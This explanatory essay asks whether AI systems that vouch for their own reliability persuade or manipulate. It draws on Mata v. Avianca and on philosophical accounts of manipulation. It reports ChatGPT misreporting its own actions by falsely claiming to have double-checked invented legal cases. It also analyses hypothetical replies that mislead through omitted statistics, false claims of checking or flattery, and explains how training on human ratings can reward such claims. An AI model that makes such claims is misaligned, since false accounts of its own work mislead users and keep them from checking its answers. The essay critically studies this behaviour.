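# When an AI System Argues for Its Own Reliability: Persuasion or Manipulation?

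## What it means for an AI to argue for its own reliability

An AI system argues for its own reliability when it responds to a user's doubt by saying something that bears on how much the user should trust it. It may repeat that its answer is correct, explain its reasoning, point to its record or apologise for an earlier mistake, as a person might. This has become a pressing issue with large language models ("models" for short), AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language, because users can question a model about its own answers and get a fluent reply.

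One early example came before a federal court in New York in 2023, in Mata v. Avianca. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents to show that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He asked it for case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases, and "the chatbot complied by making them up", as the judge, P. Kevin Castel, wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz's firm filed a brief that relied on these cases. Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. The court ordered copies, and Schwartz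 supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had also written.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case", meaning the lead precedent, and it answered yes. He then asked for its source. The reply, which the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quotes in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, began with an apology for earlier confusion, then stated that "upon double-checking" ChatGPT had found that the case "does indeed exist" and was in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. When Schwartz asked whether the other cases were fake, ChatGPT said they were real too. Six of the decisions he had submitted did not exist. Willison points out that ChatGPT had not double-checked anything, since it had no means of doing so.

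It is unclear how the exchange affected Schwartz's trust in ChatGPT, because he gave two accounts of it. In May he offered screenshots as proof that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that he asked before filing and was reassured by the answer. In a June declaration, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reprints, he said that he asked the questions after the court's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, the colleague who had signed the brief, and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges falsely named as authors of the invented opinions. The Express Tribune reported that, in a separate order, he dismissed Mata's suit because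 it was filed too late.

Invented citations still reach the courts, though less often than at the start of 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin has identified 2,334 cases involving them. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026 and 376 in the third, and mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. False reassurance also outlasted the version of ChatGPT that Schwartz used. eDiscovery Today's *Craig Ball Got ChatGPT* (2025) recounts how, in February 2025, the lawyer Craig Ball got ChatGPT to stand by eight non-existent cases, one after another. One person's test shows that the behaviour was still possible, but not how common it was.

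### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is how often a system is right, or does what it should, on a given kind of task. Trust is a person's expectation that the system will be right or act well. Reliance is acting on what the system says. Any of the three can change without the others. A lawyer may trust a research tool and still look up every citation because court rules demand it. A person may also rely on a tool they don't much trust because they have nothing else to use. Schwartz, for example, agreed at his hearing that ChatGPT had become his "last resort".

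When a user doubts an answer, the system is either right or wrong and the user either follows it or does not.

| | User follows the system | User rejects the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Useful reliance | Underuse |
| **System is wrong** | Overreliance | Useful rejection |

Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong. Underuse is rejecting it when it is right and would have helped, or never asking it at all. Schwartz's brief belongs in the lower left cell.

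The table sorts decisions by how they turned out, which is a poor guide to whether the person judged well. Someone who believes every confident paragraph will do fine as long as the system happens to be good. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, deal with this by asking what causes the trust. They call trust warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness, meaning its capacity to do the particular thing that the user trusts it to do. To test this, they propose measuring the trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If the trust does not change, something else was causing it. Their example is an attractive interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, but a user who trusts a system because of its interface would go on trusting it if the model got worse.

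Schwartz's trust seems to have been of this kind. He told the court that the invented cases had "various indicia of reliability", including captions, judges' names from the right courts and detailed legal analysis. ChatGPT could produce all of these for a case that didn't exist.

Trust can also match a system's reliability by accident. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) holds that warranted trust can be expected to be mostly appropriate, but that appropriate trust need not be warranted. Trust that is warranted in the full sense therefore matches the system's reliability on the task and would change if that reliability changed.

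This matters whenever a system tries to win over a doubter. Suppose a user doubts 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong, and follows half of each group. That makes 35 cases of underuse and 15 of overreliance. If the system then adopts a reassuring manner and the user follows 80 percent of each group, underuse falls to 14 cases and overreliance rises to 24. The user makes fewer mistakes overall, but more of the kind that got Schwartz fined, so whether the user is better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A reply that helped the user tell the right answers from the wrong ones would reduce both kinds. Jacovi and colleagues similarly argue that even if a model is right only half the time, a user can sensibly trust it on the cases where an explanation shows it tends to be right.

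### What a system can vouch for

A single answer is the easiest thing to check. A user can check whether Varghese appears in the Federal Reporter, the printed series of federal appeals decisions. Schwartz looked for the case and could not find it. Avianca's lawyers searched too, and the clerk of the court that had supposedly decided it confirmed that the opinion was not authentic. Not every answer is this easy to check, but when a question has a public answer, the user can look it up without relying on the system.

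Competence in a field is harder to check, because no single answer reveals it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools invent or misstate material 17 to 33 percent of the time, even when they retrieve documents before answering. A lawyer might check twenty answers to work out which end of that range a tool is near. She should expect three or four errors from a tool at the low end and six or seven from one at the high end, but either tool could easily make five by chance. Her twenty questions must also resemble the ones she will ask later.

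The lawyers' conduct in Mata v. Avianca shows how that last condition fails. Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases in it, relying on Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years. Schwartz's long record was presumably good, but by his own account he had practised only in state courts, and the brief depended on a treaty and on federal bankruptcy law.

Honesty is even harder to check. The user wants to know whether anything besides accuracy shapes the answers, such as the developer's commercial interest or a tendency to please. A good record does not settle this, because a system that was accurate on everything except its maker's products would have nearly the same record as one that was accurate throughout. Asking the system does not settle it either. Honest and dishonest sources would both claim to be honest, so the claim carries little weight unless the user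 already trusts the source. Useful evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as outside tests or the developer's training records, and a user in mid-conversation seldom has either.

It is an open question whether a model has motives as a person does, but ChatGPT's reply about Varghese can be explained without them. Willison suggests that ChatGPT replied as it did because its training text contained many exchanges in which someone asks "are you sure?" and someone else answers that they have double-checked. The reply was still a claim about the system's own conduct, and Schwartz could not check it the way he could check whether a case existed. Many current systems can search databases, so the same claim may now be true. A user can confirm it if the interface shows the search, but otherwise has to trust the system.

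For most questions people ask a model, they can look up whether an answer is correct. Checking many answers gives them a rough idea of the model's competence, but no number of checks can establish its motives. Forecasts are one exception to the rule that a single answer is easier to check than competence, because people can inspect a forecaster's past record before they can check a forecast for next year.

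### The forms it takes

A system can vouch for itself in several ways:

- It can state its confidence, as in "I am about 90 percent sure". Over many answers a user can compare such figures with the results.
- It can explain how it reached the answer. For Jacovi and colleagues this supports trust only if the user grasps the process that really produced the answer and finds that process sound.
- It can defend the answer against an objection, with new evidence or by mere repetition. In 2023 ChatGPT repeated itself and added the names of two databases.
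- It can cite a record, such as test scores. These count for as much as the tests resemble the user's own questions.
- It can apologise for an error, which concedes the point at hand and may restore some trust for the next one.
- It can promise to do better. A model that carries no memory from one conversation to the next may have no way of keeping the promise.

These often occur together. In two sentences, ChatGPT gave Schwartz an apology, a claim to have checked and a defence of its original answer. A system can also discourage trust in its answers. When a writer for The New Republic asked ChatGPT for cases on the same treaty, it warned that it could not browse legal databases and recommended a legal professional. It then offered a case anyway, which as far as the writer could tell did not exist. The warning was accurate, but a reader who took it as a sign that the rest of the answer was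 careful would have been mistaken.

### Persuading about a source and persuading about a topic

When ChatGPT assured Schwartz that the cases it cited were real, it gave him a reason to believe whatever else it told him. If it had only persuaded him that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, he would have held a single false belief about the treaty.

Suppose a user thinks a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, and an AI system then affirms it. If the user believes the system is right 60 percent of the time on such questions, whether the claim is true or false, their estimate should rise to about 14 percent. If they believe it is right 90 percent of the time, their estimate should rise to 50 percent. The two cases differ only in the user's opinion of the system, which will also affect how much they believe its later answers.

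Believing that a source is reliable also changes how a person interprets evidence against it. When Schwartz could not find Varghese, he blamed his search because he was sure that ChatGPT had found the case somewhere. "Maybe it's unpublished," he recalled thinking. "Maybe access is difficult to get." He made the same assumption when Avianca stated plainly in its brief that the cases could not be found.

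Mistakes about a source are harder to undo than mistakes about a single claim. A user who learns that one claim is false can drop it, but one who learns that a source is bad has to recheck everything they took from it, and may no longer remember where much of it came from. Undeserved distrust also spreads beyond a single claim, because it leads the user to discount good answers the system gives later.

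The line between the two kinds of persuasion is not perfectly sharp. If a system makes an argument about a treaty, and the user checks it and finds it sound, the user will and should think somewhat better of the system. That opinion is based on work the user has examined, whereas an assurance tries to raise the user's opinion of the system before the user has examined the work.

### Two separate questions

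There is a case that an AI system should not try to change a user's distrust at all. The system is a party to the dispute, the user can check little of what it says about itself, and if it succeeds, that affects how the user judges whatever it says later. Distrust may be the user's only protection. But a user who rejects a correct answer can be harmed, sometimes seriously, and a system that gives way whenever someone doubts it leaves that user with the mistake.

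A person can accept that an AI system may argue for its own reliability and still think that some ways of doing so are manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning. A working link to an opinion on a court's website would have let Schwartz judge for himself. Instead, ChatGPT told him it had double-checked when it had not, which made it harder for him to judge. That claim would have been just as false, and no more excusable, if Varghese had been a real case and ChatGPT had been right to stand by it.

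## What separates rational persuasion from manipulation

ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked Varghese is an easy case, because hardly anyone would defend it. Most of what a system might say to a doubter is harder to classify. Philosophers broadly agree that manipulation differs from both honest argument and outright force. They disagree about what the difference is, so one may condemn a reply that another would accept.

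### Six replies to one doubt

Suppose a woman asks a model whether she can take a newly prescribed medicine with one she already takes. The model says that she can. This is correct, but she doubts it. The model might reply in any of these ways:

- A: It links the official leaflet for the new medicine and tells her which heading to look under.
- B: It says that pharmacists tested it on questions about combining medicines and found 90 percent of its answers right, and it links the test.
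- C: It says that 98 percent of its answers to medical questions are right. This is true, but it leaves out the 90 percent figure for questions like hers.
- D: It says that it has double-checked the answer. It has not.
- E: It compliments her on how carefully she thinks about her health, and adds that millions of people trust it.
- F: It explains how it reached the answer. The explanation is sincere, in the sense that nothing in the system marks it as false, but the model reached the answer in some other way.

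In each case she comes round, takes both medicines and is fine.

Replies A and B are rational persuasion on almost any definition. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts an AI system's output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's beliefs or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The leaflet is evidence about the medicines, and the test result is evidence about the model. None of the replies is coercion, since none threatens her. Replies C to F fall somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but not everything in between is manipulation. For example, people who dress up for a job interview are neither arguing nor threatening, and few would call them manipulators.

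Most accounts of manipulation were written with people in mind, so it helps to first assume that the model has aims, as a human adviser does, and then ask whether that assumption is justified.

### Getting round a person's reason

One natural idea is that manipulation changes what people believe or do by bypassing their deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) illustrates this with the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes the viewer want a Coke.

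None of the six replies works like that. The lie in D depends on her reasoning. She correctly infers that a checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one, and she goes wrong only because the premise is false. A definition of manipulation that excludes a plain lie is too narrow to be much use.

A looser definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. It covers E, since her carefulness has no bearing on whether the medicines mix. But it also covers graphic warnings that give smokers no new information, and a parent who asks a child to imagine being treated the same way. It is plausible that feelings are often a proper part of reasoning, and that these appeals are therefore rational. But that leaves open which appeals to feeling are proper, and this is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

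Several philosophers have therefore stopped defining manipulation as bypassing reasoning and define it as damaging reasoning instead. Massimo Renzo, whom the encyclopedia quotes, holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fall short, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. This definition covers C, D and E, and it can apply even when the model's answer is correct. Its weakness is that "reasons" could mean the facts, in which case D moved her towards what she had most reason to believe, or the evidence she had, which D corrupted. Renzo's condition needs something like the evidence reading to count D as manipulation, at least where the only thing at stake is whether to take the medicines.

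### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes a manipulator as adjusting three levers in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what is important. Noggle holds that an influencer acts manipulatively by trying to move someone away from these ideals, as the influencer understands them.

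Reply D counts as manipulation on Noggle's account because it attempts to create a false belief. So does reply C, although every word of it is true. It leaves the woman thinking that one such answer in fifty is wrong, whereas reply B tells her that it is one in ten, and she may then decide to ask a pharmacist as well. Noggle gives the similar example of a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes on overheads and salaries. Reply E is also manipulation, because it directs her attention to a compliment and a crowd. It resembles Noggle's example of Hansel, who sulks so that Gretel will give his choice of restaurant more weight than it deserves.

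F passes this test. Noggle thinks that accusing a sincere person of manipulation makes no more sense than accusing someone of lying for saying what she honestly but wrongly believes. He judges influence by the influencer's own standards partly to keep manipulation parallel to lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. He also argues that under any other standard, people could manipulate without knowing it, which would make a rule against manipulation hard to follow. He accepts the awkward consequence that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse.

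Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard based on whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. F looks manipulative by that standard, because it leaves the woman with a false belief about how the model got its answer. So the verdict on F depends almost entirely on which standard applies.

Noggle's account has a clear advantage over the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, because it can explain why the same technique is manipulative in one case and harmless in another. On his account, describing starving children vividly so that someone gives their suffering the attention it deserves is not manipulative, even though it works on the emotions.

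Nagging is the hard case for Noggle. A teenager who nags for a phone need not create any false belief or misplaced emotion, and the parent may simply give in. According to the encyclopedia's summary of *Manipulation* (Noggle 2025), pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. That is a mistake, just as holding a false belief is, so Noggle treats manipulation in general as influence that works by inducing mistakes. This probably doesn't cover every case, since a parent might sensibly decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone, and the nagging would still seem manipulative.

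### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their fuller definition, quoted in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), adds that the influence is intentional and exploits some vulnerability in how the target makes decisions. AI researchers still use the idea of hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experts as distinguishing rational persuasion from influence on people "without their full awareness or understanding".

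This view is appealing because hiddenness separates manipulation from both argument and threats, which happen in the open. It also fits C and D, because the woman can't see the figure that the model left out, or that no check took place. In F she knows just as little about how the answer arose, but nobody is hiding it from her on purpose, so F doesn't count as manipulation if the hiding must be intentional.

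E is a problem for the account because the compliment is in plain view, so whether its influence is hidden depends on the user. If she recognises it as flattery, the influence is not hidden and she has not been manipulated. If a less wary user warms to the model without noticing why, the same words count as manipulation. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that whether someone has acted manipulatively should not depend on how alert the victim is. He also has a political worry that if manipulation disappears once people notice it, the obvious remedy is to teach the public to notice it, and manipulators can carry on as before.

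Klenk describes cases in which the influence is open. In one, taken from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. Barnhill thinks that such a guilt trip can be manipulative even when it is obvious to its victim. In one of Klenk's own cases, Zaire works in online marketing and doesn't plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her decision anyway.

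Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that someone who sees the influence and yields has either accepted a bad reason or been unable to resist, and that neither is manipulation. Carroll and colleagues similarly hold that someone who knows about the influence is persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. This distinction fits Janice's case badly, because she didn't really assent to her father's tactics and nobody forced her to stay at home.

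A hidden-influence criterion for AI systems must also specify what has to be hidden. Carroll and colleagues list several things that a user may not know, including how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, and even that a system is operating at all. Hardly any user knows how a model came to write a particular reply, and its designers don't fully understand it either. If that kind of ignorance were enough, even the link to the leaflet would be hidden influence. A usable criterion would have to cover only what would change the weight she gives to the reply, such as the missing figure in C.

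### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulators are careless about reasons. Someone acts manipulatively when they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Someone who knows that good reasons exist still acts manipulatively if they did not choose the method in order to reveal them.

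One way to apply this is to ask whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it revealed nothing. "I have double-checked" and a compliment would both work equally well for any answer on any subject, so D and E are manipulative. C is too, assuming the model picked the 98 percent figure because it sounds impressive. A and B pass if the model gave the leaflet and the test result because of what they show.

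A system might attach links because users prefer replies that have them, whatever the links lead to. Under that last condition of Klenk's account, it would be acting manipulatively even when a link happened to lead to the right leaflet. The New York court case gives this view some support, though it seems harsh. When ChatGPT told Schwartz that the Varghese case was in Westlaw and LexisNexis, its answer had the form of a reference but gave him no reason to believe that the case existed.

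F could be either persuasion or manipulation. If the explanation shows why the two medicines don't interact, it gives the woman real reasons to believe the answer, even though the model didn't use those reasons to reach it. Klenk's account would rule out manipulation if the model explained itself to give her those reasons, but not if it did so because people find explanations satisfying.

The usual complaint is that this definition covers far too much. It would count most sales talk as manipulation, along with much of what parents say to small children. Klenk accepts this. He uses "manipulation" as a neutral term and treats whether a given case is wrong as a separate question. In later work, he also changed the label from "carelessness" to "indifference". *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care.

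The drawback of Klenk's neutral definition, however, is that people usually mean to criticise something when they call it manipulation, and under this definition they would still have to say what was wrong with it.

### Pressure short of coercion

One of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation comes from medicine. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. On this account, an influence is manipulative if it penalizes refusal without going as far as coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say an influence becomes coercive when its incentives are so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist them.

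Of the six replies, only E comes close. It praises the woman, which makes it a little awkward for her to contradict it, and "millions trust it" hints that she is the odd one out, but the pressure is slight. A model that said it felt hurt by her doubts would be a better example.

D exerts no pressure, so manipulation can't consist only of pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among others. In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined two forms, holding that manipulators either deceive or play on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases than either half alone, but it doesn't explain why deceiving people and wearing them down should both be called manipulation.

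Excessive influence isn't always manipulative either. The encyclopedia describes someone who keeps offering good arguments after being told that the arguments are unwelcome. Similarly, a model that sent the woman the leaflet for the fifth time would be overdoing it but not manipulating her.

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined. Cohen (2025) treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a vulnerability or being hard to see through, and holds that no set of them is necessary and sufficient. An influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clear cases, in which one person seems to operate another like a machine. On this view, the six replies would differ in degree, with no sharp line between manipulation and persuasion.

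### Where the accounts agree

| Reply | Bypasses reason | Faulty mental state | Hidden influence | Carelessness about reasons | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: official leaflet | No | No | No | No, if given to inform | No |
| B: accuracy on such questions | No | No | No | No, if given to inform | No |
| C: overall accuracy only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| D: false claim to have checked | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
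| E: flattery and popularity | Only on the loose reading | Yes | Only if she doesn't notice | Yes | Slightly |
| F: sincere but inaccurate explanation | No | Only on an objective standard | No | Depends on why the model gives it | No |

The accounts agree more than the philosophical disputes suggest. The leaflet and the specific accuracy figure are acceptable on every account, provided the model offers them for what they show. C and D fail on the three accounts that deal best with deception, and pass on two because those accounts ignore it. C does as badly as D, even though people tend to consider a misleading statistic a much smaller offence than a lie.

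Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we can ask whether the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation is a problem, without settling the definition. In C that feature is an omission, in D a falsehood, in E an irrelevant appeal, and in F a mismatch between the explanation and the process. Researchers who test models for manipulation work in a similar way. The benchmark *CogManip* (2026), for example, distinguishes invoking false authority from winning trust by catering excessively to the user.

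### A correct answer does not excuse the method

All six replies lead the woman to the same true belief about her medicines, and she comes to no harm. Someone might therefore call D a white lie that spared her needless worry.

But D would have persuaded her just as easily if the answer had been wrong. In that case the leaflet would have warned her against the combination, if she read it. She was lucky that the model was right, because nothing in D helped her check the answer. In Renzo's terms, she did the right thing for the wrong reason. She also now believes that this model checks its answers when someone questions them, and she may rely on that belief next time.

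El-Sayed and colleagues separate two kinds of harm that persuasion can do. Outcome harm is a result of the persuasion, such as an injury or a financial loss. Process harm lies in how the persuasion influences someone's thinking. They note that, on many accounts, manipulation always involves some process harm, even if the result is good, because it fails to respect the person's autonomy. They criticize existing efforts to limit the harms of AI persuasion for concentrating on outcomes. Such efforts would miss D, since its outcome was fine.

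Persuasion can also lead to harm without being manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded, by good arguments, to feed a child a nutritious meal and can't know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Reply A could go wrong in the same way. The leaflet might be accurate for most patients, while the woman has an undiagnosed kidney condition. She would have reasoned well from good evidence and still been harmed, but that wouldn't make the leaflet manipulation.

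Whether a good outcome can justify manipulation is a separate question, and few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. In the encyclopedia's example, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and most people would approve. But on a common view, the interrogator should still use an honest method if one will work. That view makes D very hard to defend in the medicine case, because the leaflet was available. D is easier to defend when no such evidence exists, but that is also when the user is least likely to catch a mistake.

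Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, and points out that much of it merely smooths social life, as when someone uses charm to calm another person's insecurities. Telling an anxious patient that she was right to ask would be this innocent kind of manipulation. He has a point about some versions of E, but his view is less convincing when charm replaces evidence about whether two medicines are safe together.

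Real replies will often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise while also shaming a client about their body. A model could easily send the leaflet and a compliment in one message. The leaflet would still be good evidence, and she could check it while ignoring the compliment.

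### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

So far we have assumed that the model has aims. One objection is that it has none, or none of the right kind. Noggle in 1996 defined manipulation by the intention to lead someone astray, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require intention. If a model merely produces likely text, then on these definitions it can mislead a user but not manipulate them.

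These definitions may be too strict even for people. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get their way while being reckless about how, and need not realise they are manipulating. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, though Joan has no such conscious purpose. Small children also manipulate their parents before they can form elaborate plans about anyone's mental states. These cases weaken the claim that manipulation needs a deliberate plan to mislead. They don't prove that a model can manipulate, since Joan and the children have minds and presumably wants of some sort.

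Carroll and colleagues define a system as having an incentive to behave in a certain way if that behavior increases the reward it receives in training. To find such incentives, they suggest drawing a diagram with arrows running from the system's actions, through whatever those actions affect, to the reward. If a path runs through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs.

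Many developers train models on human feedback, where people rate replies and training favours the kinds they rate highly. In the medicine case, the reply would affect the rater's confidence in it, which would then affect the score. If raters can't see whether the model checked anything, "I have double-checked" raises their confidence and the score whether or not it is true, and training will tend to make the model say it more often. If raters could see a log of the model's searches, the same sentence would lower the score whenever it was false. This can happen without anyone wanting users to believe a falsehood. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that language models often take an authoritative tone when they are wrong because that tone may have fooled the people who rated them.

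A system may never learn to act on an incentive to manipulate, so the incentive alone doesn't prove manipulation. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a notion of intent that doesn't require a mind. A system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One test they discuss is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. To apply this test to D, a researcher could arrange things so that claims of double-checking no longer reassured anyone. Switching to another phrase that worked would look like planning, while repeating the old one would look more like habit.

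Carroll and colleagues concede that a definition of manipulation that includes intent is hard to apply, because nobody agrees on how to measure intent in an AI system. They also concede that a definition without intent will sometimes count accidents as manipulation, such as a misleading reply that a system tries once at random during training.

Klenk sets aside accidental effects and asks whether a method of influence is there because it reveals reasons or for some other purpose. He suggests that people who share fake news are often showing which group they belong to, so the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain what they share. A companion post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, includes generative AI among the sources of non-accidental influence. By Klenk's test, D is manipulative if the model produces it because it reassures people, even if the model has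 no desires.

But Klenk's approach could label too many replies manipulative. He once suggested that most AI systems might be incapable of aiming to reveal reasons, because they could not grasp what makes one thing a reason for another. On that premise, every reply from such a system would be manipulative, even one that links to an official leaflet. The premise looks weaker for current models, which can often tell a relevant consideration from an irrelevant one. The aim could also belong to the developers. If they train a model to link official leaflets because leaflets let people judge for themselves, the method is meant to reveal reasons, regardless of what the model understands.

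Others look for the intention outside the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) says it might be found in the designers, the purpose of the product, the user, or the effects that someone should have foreseen, much as in negligence law. This works well for a company that writes flattery into its system's instructions, but less well when a system acts in ways its makers neither chose nor expected. Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), cite the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, although Google did not intend it to persuade him of this. For that reason, they define AI persuasion without reference to intent.

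El-Sayed and colleagues similarly define manipulation to cover outputs that are likely to change someone's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The definition mentions neither intention nor hiddenness, although Susser co-wrote the paper. This makes it much easier to apply to a model, because an evaluator needs to assess only the reply and its probable effects.

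Whether the result counts as manipulation is disputed. Sven Nyholm prefers to call such influences "manipulation-like", and others accept that technologies manipulate in a looser sense than people do. The woman with the medicines is no better informed whichever word is used, but the word may affect whom she can blame. If D is the model's manipulation, it is still unclear what holding the model responsible would mean, and Carroll and colleagues insist that talk of a system's intent does not excuse its designers.

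The dispute matters most for reply F. A person who gives a sincere but mistaken account of their own reasoning has normally made an honest error. A model that does so might have made a similar error, or its training might have favoured convincing explanations over accurate ones. The woman can't tell which from the reply, and the developer may not know either. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another. If he is right, sincerity might excuse a pharmacist who gave reply F but not a model that did.

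## When a source's word about itself is evidence

Even if the woman with the two medicines knew that the model was sincere, she would still have to decide how much to trust what it said about itself, because a model that sincerely overrates its own accuracy would reassure her just as warmly as one that judges it correctly.

### How far "I am reliable" should move her

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, puts a number on this. What matters is the likelihood ratio: the probability that a reliable system would give the assurance, divided by the probability that an unreliable one would. The rule is then:

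odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose she gives the model a 0.60 chance of being reliable on questions like hers, which is odds of 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. The model then tells her that it is reliable. If 95 percent of reliable systems and 90 percent of unreliable ones would say so, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Her odds rise to about 1.58, a probability of 0.61, so she has learned almost nothing from the claim.

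Suppose that instead of making the claim, the model passes an outside check that 90 percent of reliable systems and 20 percent of unreliable ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so her odds rise to 6.75, which is a probability of 0.87 that the model is reliable.

The same sums are easier to follow with 100 systems, of which 60 are reliable and 40 are not.

| What she observes | Reliable systems | Unreliable systems | Chance that the system is reliable |
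|---|---|---|---|
| It claims to be reliable | 57 | 36 | 0.61 |
| It makes no such claim | 3 | 4 | 0.43 |
| It passes the check | 54 | 8 | 0.87 |
| It fails the check | 6 | 32 | 0.16 |

Among the reliable systems, slightly more make the claim than pass the check. The check is still much better evidence, because only 8 of the 40 unreliable systems pass it, while 36 of them make the claim. The table also shows that staying silent would hurt a system more than making the claim helps it, because nearly all the systems make the claim.

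Repetition doesn't help much either, because a system that has vouched for itself once will probably do it again whether or not it is reliable. Even if every assurance counted as new evidence, it would take 28 of them to equal one passed check. An assurance can even count against a system. If 90 percent of unreliable systems vouched for themselves and only 70 percent of reliable ones did, her estimate would fall to 0.54.

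These percentages are only illustrations, and a user has little idea what the real ones are, though most of us have a rough sense of how careful and careless people talk. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

There is some reason to think the real likelihood ratio is close to 1. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced where models get their statements about their own minds. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the text that models are first trained on, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers train them on afterwards. Šekrst argues that two conditions, reference and causation, decide whether such a statement is evidence for what it reports. Roughly, the words must be about the system, and the state they describe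 must help produce them.

The same test applies to statements about accuracy. A model that learned to call itself reliable from its example dialogues would say so however accurate it was. If its training rewarded confident claims only on the subjects where it did well, its accuracy would be part of the reason it makes them, and they would be stronger evidence. Whether models can track their own accuracy in this way is an empirical question.

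### Cheap talk and disclosure

Economists reach a similar conclusion by asking what a speaker stands to gain. They call a message cheap talk if the listener can't verify it and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it, with consequences for both. They found that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

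Suppose a developer knows how accurate its system is on a user's kind of question, and the user considers every figure from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The user wants to rely on the system exactly as much as its accuracy warrants, but the developer wants 10 points more reliance than that. Exact figures can't stay credible, because a developer with a 60 percent system would announce 70 and users would learn to discount such claims.

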